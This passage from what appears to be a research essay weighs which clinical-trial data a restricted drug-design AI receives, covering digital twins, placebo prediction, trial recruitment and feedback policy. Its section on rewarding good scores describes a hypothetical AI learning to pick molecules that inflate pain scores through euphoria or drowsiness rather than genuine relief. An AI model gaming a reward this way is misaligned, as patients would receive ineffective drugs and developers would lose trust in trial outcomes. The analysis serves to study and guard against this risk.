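Predicted control outcomes, often called digital twins, have the most support from regulators. A model trained on earlier patients predicts how each new participant would do on the control treatment. *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (2026) explains that statisticians then adjust the trial's results for this prediction, as the FDA already recommends for other measurements that predict the outcome. The adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated drug effect by about 1 − R², where R is the correlation between predicted and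 actual outcomes.

*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) describes a test of this method on AWARE, a completed trial with 453 people who had early Alzheimer's disease. Researchers trained a model on data from 6,736 other people, and its predictions reduced the unexplained variance by 9 to 15%, which implies a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4. The same reduction would mean the knee trial needed 54 to 57 patients per group instead of 63.

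A poor prediction does little harm here, because the trial still compares real patients in randomly assigned groups. Yang (2026), in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, warns that replacing the control group with predictions is much riskier. If medical care has improved since the earlier patients were treated, the predicted controls will do worse than real ones would. The drug will then look more effective than it is, and researchers won't be able to detect the error from the trial's own data.

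Whether a digital twin models behavior depends on the endpoint. Cholesterol on placebo depends mostly on biology, while predicting pain on placebo includes predicting how hope affects a patient's answers. Nunes, Furrer and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the Prediction and Understanding of Placebo Responses in Chronic Back Pain*, used language models to analyze interviews with back pain patients. They predicted with 74% accuracy who would improve on placebo, and with 70% accuracy in a second trial. The useful cues included anxiety, resignation and hope. But only 20 people received placebo in the second trial, and coin-toss guesses would get at least 14 of 20 right about 6% of the time.

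Questionnaires did less well in *Placebo analgesia persistence* (2026), where the best model was 36.7% accurate at predicting how many times out of five a person would respond to placebo. The evidence on dropout is weaker still. MedPath's *Cognivia Launches AI-Powered Dashboard to Predict Clinical Trial Dropout and Placebo Response* repeats a company's claim of 93% accuracy in a diabetes trial. If 7% of participants dropped out, predicting that everyone would stay would be just as accurate.

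Patient matching has better evidence. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 4,476 patients to screening by AI or by staff. In the same period, the AI found 458 eligible patients and the staff found 284. Callers who didn't know which method had found each patient then invited them to join, and 35 patients from the AI group and 19 from the staff group enrolled. The calls persuaded a similar share of eligible patients in both groups, about 8% in the AI group and 7% in the staff group, so the AI helped by finding more candidates.

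Many matching tools have had no such test. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies and found that fewer than half had applied the AI to an actual trial. Matching also requires reading doctors' notes, which describe patients' worries and habits as well as their diseases, so it suits an ordinary AI better than a restricted one.

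The same is true of checking endpoints. Aggarwal and Bhatt describe a test on data from DELIVER, a heart failure trial, in which AI judged whether possible hospitalizations for heart failure were genuine and passed uncertain cases to doctors. This reduced manual work by 84%, and the estimated effect of the drug barely changed.

Tools that check whether patients take their medication can easily go from measuring something physical to modeling behavior. *Objective Assessment of Medication Adherence Through Automated Pill Detection* (2026) describes counting pills in images, which requires recognizing objects but not predicting anyone's actions. *Artificial intelligence-based tools for patient support to enhance medication adherence* (2025) describes AiCure, an app that films patients taking their pills, flags suspicious behavior for human review, and predicts future adherence from past doses.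 To do this well, an AI has to learn when people skip pills and how they try to hide it.

Filming doses can work without AI. *Participant Adherence in Repeated-Dose Clinical Studies Using Video-Based Observation* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff could verify 97% of 17,619 scheduled doses from videos that participants recorded themselves. The participants were healthy volunteers, mostly in short trials, so patients in a year-long trial might be less reliable. *Digital interventions in medication adherence* (2025) cites a study of only 28 stroke patients in which adherence was 100% with an AI app and 50% without it.

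Simulated participants are the most ambitious of these tools and so far among the least reliable. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the results of two experiments that had used payments and messages to promote COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. Without data from the experiments, the models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points. Training them on data from a fifth of the participants fixed most of that error, but their estimates of the payments' and messages' effects were still no more accurate than assuming no effect.

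In Sweden, adding the simulated answers to real ones improved precision as much as recruiting up to 15% more people would have. A simple regression on four questions about vaccines did almost as well. The models were old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones might do better.

On this evidence, an ordinary AI is most useful in trials for reading records, and much less proven at predicting what patients will do. A company that limits it to reading records would therefore lose little now, though that could change as models improve.

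### What to send back after a trial

A designer that never learns how its molecules performed may repeat the same mistake. But the results that explain a failure best often describe people. There are four main options:

| What goes back | What the AI can learn about the drug | What it can learn about people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pass or fail | Whether the drug beat the comparison | Almost nothing |
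| Biomarkers | Whether the drug reached its target and changed the disease | Little, if people send only group averages |
| Full records | Also its effects on symptoms, mood and daily life | A great deal |

A pass or fail result alone can mislead the AI when human behavior caused the failure. Suppose a drug has a 25% chance of working before its trial. If the trial has 80% power and a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug, a failure lowers the drug's chance of working to about 6%. But if half the patients skip their pills and power falls to 29%, as in the knee example, a failure lowers it only to about 20%. An AI that treats both failures alike will abandon good targets. People should therefore check adherence before giving the AI a result, and report a failure like the second one as inconclusive.

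Biomarkers help show why a drug failed. If the drug blocked its enzyme but the disease didn't change, the target was probably wrong. If it never blocked the enzyme, the molecule or the dose was at fault, or patients didn't take the drug. But a drug can improve a biomarker and still cause serious harm, as did the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats and more than doubled deaths. People should therefore give the AI the number of deaths in each group as well as the biomarker results, since death counts reveal very little about how people think.

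Laboratory data can also contain information about behavior. In ordinary care, doctors order more tests when they suspect a problem. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that severely ill patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) notes that the pattern of missing values may contain information about the patient's situation. Trials reduce this problem by testing everyone on a fixed schedule, but a run of missing values still shows when someone left the trial. Giving the AI only group averages, after people have dealt with the missing data, hides most of this information.

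The obesity drug rimonabant blocks CB1, a receptor found in the brain as well as in fat, liver and muscle. Patients who took it lost weight and their blood fats improved. But in trials with about 4,100 participants, the odds of depressed mood were about 2.5 times as high on the drug as on placebo, according to *Overview of Novel Mechanisms in Obesity Pharmacotherapy and Implications for Cardiovascular Disease* (2026). The drug left the market in 2008. Weight measurements and cholesterol tests would not have revealed the harm to mood, so an AI that received only biomarkers would have counted rimonabant as a success and designed more drugs like it.

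Researchers responded to the reports of depression by setting a chemical requirement that new drugs block CB1 without entering the brain. *The Endocannabinoid System in the Development and Treatment of Obesity* (2025) describes the shift to molecules that cross less easily from the blood into the brain. *Discovery of a Peripherally Directed CB1 Receptor Antagonist That Restores Insulin Signaling* (2026) reports 53 new CB1 blockers, including one with a permanent electric charge that should help keep it out of the brain. An AI could work on meeting that requirement without knowing what depression is.

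This kind of translation is the best way to give the AI what patients report, but it works only if people correctly identify the cause. It can also come late. *Therapeutically relevant rimonabant exposure drives epigenetic remodeling in neuronal cells* (2026) notes that researchers often detect psychiatric side effects only in phase 3 or after approval. Full records might let an AI spot a pattern that people missed, such as a chemical group that makes patients irritable. Developers who withhold those records have to accept learning some things more slowly or not at all.

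A reasonable policy is therefore to give the restricted AI group averages for biomarkers, the number of deaths, a judgment about whether the trial was a fair test, and chemical requirements written by people. People should keep the full records and may use an ordinary AI to search them.

### The danger of rewarding good scores

Developers might go further and reward the AI for molecules that improve patients' pain scores. This could go wrong even if the AI started with no knowledge of people. The danger is an inference from how selection works, and researchers have not observed it in a drug program.

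A pain score can improve because the disease is better, but also because the patient is drowsy, feels euphoric, or notices a side effect and concludes that the pill isn't a placebo. A molecule that causes any of the last three could earn a reward without treating the disease. The AI could learn that molecules with certain features score well without understanding euphoria.

Suppose genuine relief and false relief vary independently among candidate molecules, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If T is genuine relief, F is false relief and *s* is how far a molecule's total score exceeds the average, then

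expected genuine relief above average = *s* × var(T) / (var(T) + var(F))

The two variances are equal, so on average half of a high score's distance above the mean is error. The best of four molecules would score about 0.4 points above the mean, of which 0.2 would be error. The best of a million would score about 2.1 points above it, and about 1 point of that would be error, which is as much as the working drug achieves in the knee example.

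Rewarding an AI with real trial results would create only slow, weak pressure toward false relief, because no company can test a million molecules in patients. *Thoughts on Human Models* warns about a much stronger pressure, which could arise if developers trained a program on old trial records to predict pain scores, then let the AI search for molecules that the program rated highly. That program would be a human model, even if its only output was a number.

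This would also make the trial a less independent check, because the AI would be selecting molecules for their effect on patients' answers. Developers should reward the AI for physical results, such as blocking a pain channel, and have people interpret patients' scores. They could also reject molecules that enter the brain, but this would rule out useful painkillers such as morphine.

### Competition from unrestricted AI

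Even if this division of labor is safer, companies may not choose it. A competitor could use one unrestricted AI to pick the target, design the molecule, plan the trial, recruit patients and learn from every record. That competitor might reach the market sooner. Based on the cost figures given earlier, saving a year of phase 3 is worth roughly $90 million per approved drug.

The main reply is that a better molecule is just as valuable whoever tests it. The developer of a restricted AI can license the molecule to a company that runs trials with any staff or software. The restricted AI then has to compete only at designing molecules, where knowledge of people matters least. Good design can also remove a behavioral problem, as when lenacapavir replaced a daily pill with two injections a year.

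Koyun's experiment gives this reply some support, because it tested how well AI can forecast the effects of drugs in trials. Models predicted the difference between the treatment and comparison groups in 878 comparisons from 655 trials, once with information about the drug and once without it. Koyun then calculated

interventional skill = 1 − (error with the drug information / error without it)

where error means the average squared error. A model trained only on registry data scored −0.12, so the information made its predictions slightly worse. Claude Sonnet 5, a general language model, scored 0.20, far below the 0.82 that Koyun estimated was attainable. Knowing about people had evidently not made it a good judge of which drugs work. Koyun suggests that what skill it had came from reading about pharmacology and the effects of drug classes. A restricted AI could learn much of that too, although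 reports of those effects often include patients' symptoms.

The reply has weaknesses. An unrestricted AI may also be better at chemistry, if it has learned to reason well from a wider range of human writing. Filtering medicine out of small models did little damage to their ability in biology, but that doesn't show developers could filter out psychology with as little damage. The unrestricted AI would also learn more from each failed trial, so its lead could grow over time. And the developer of a restricted AI would probably have to share its profits with the company that runs the trials.

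These disadvantages should be smallest for drugs such as antivirals, because laboratory tests can show whether the drug stops the virus and viral load can show whether it works in patients. They should be largest for migraine drugs, where much of what a designer needs to learn from a failed trial comes from patients' own reports.
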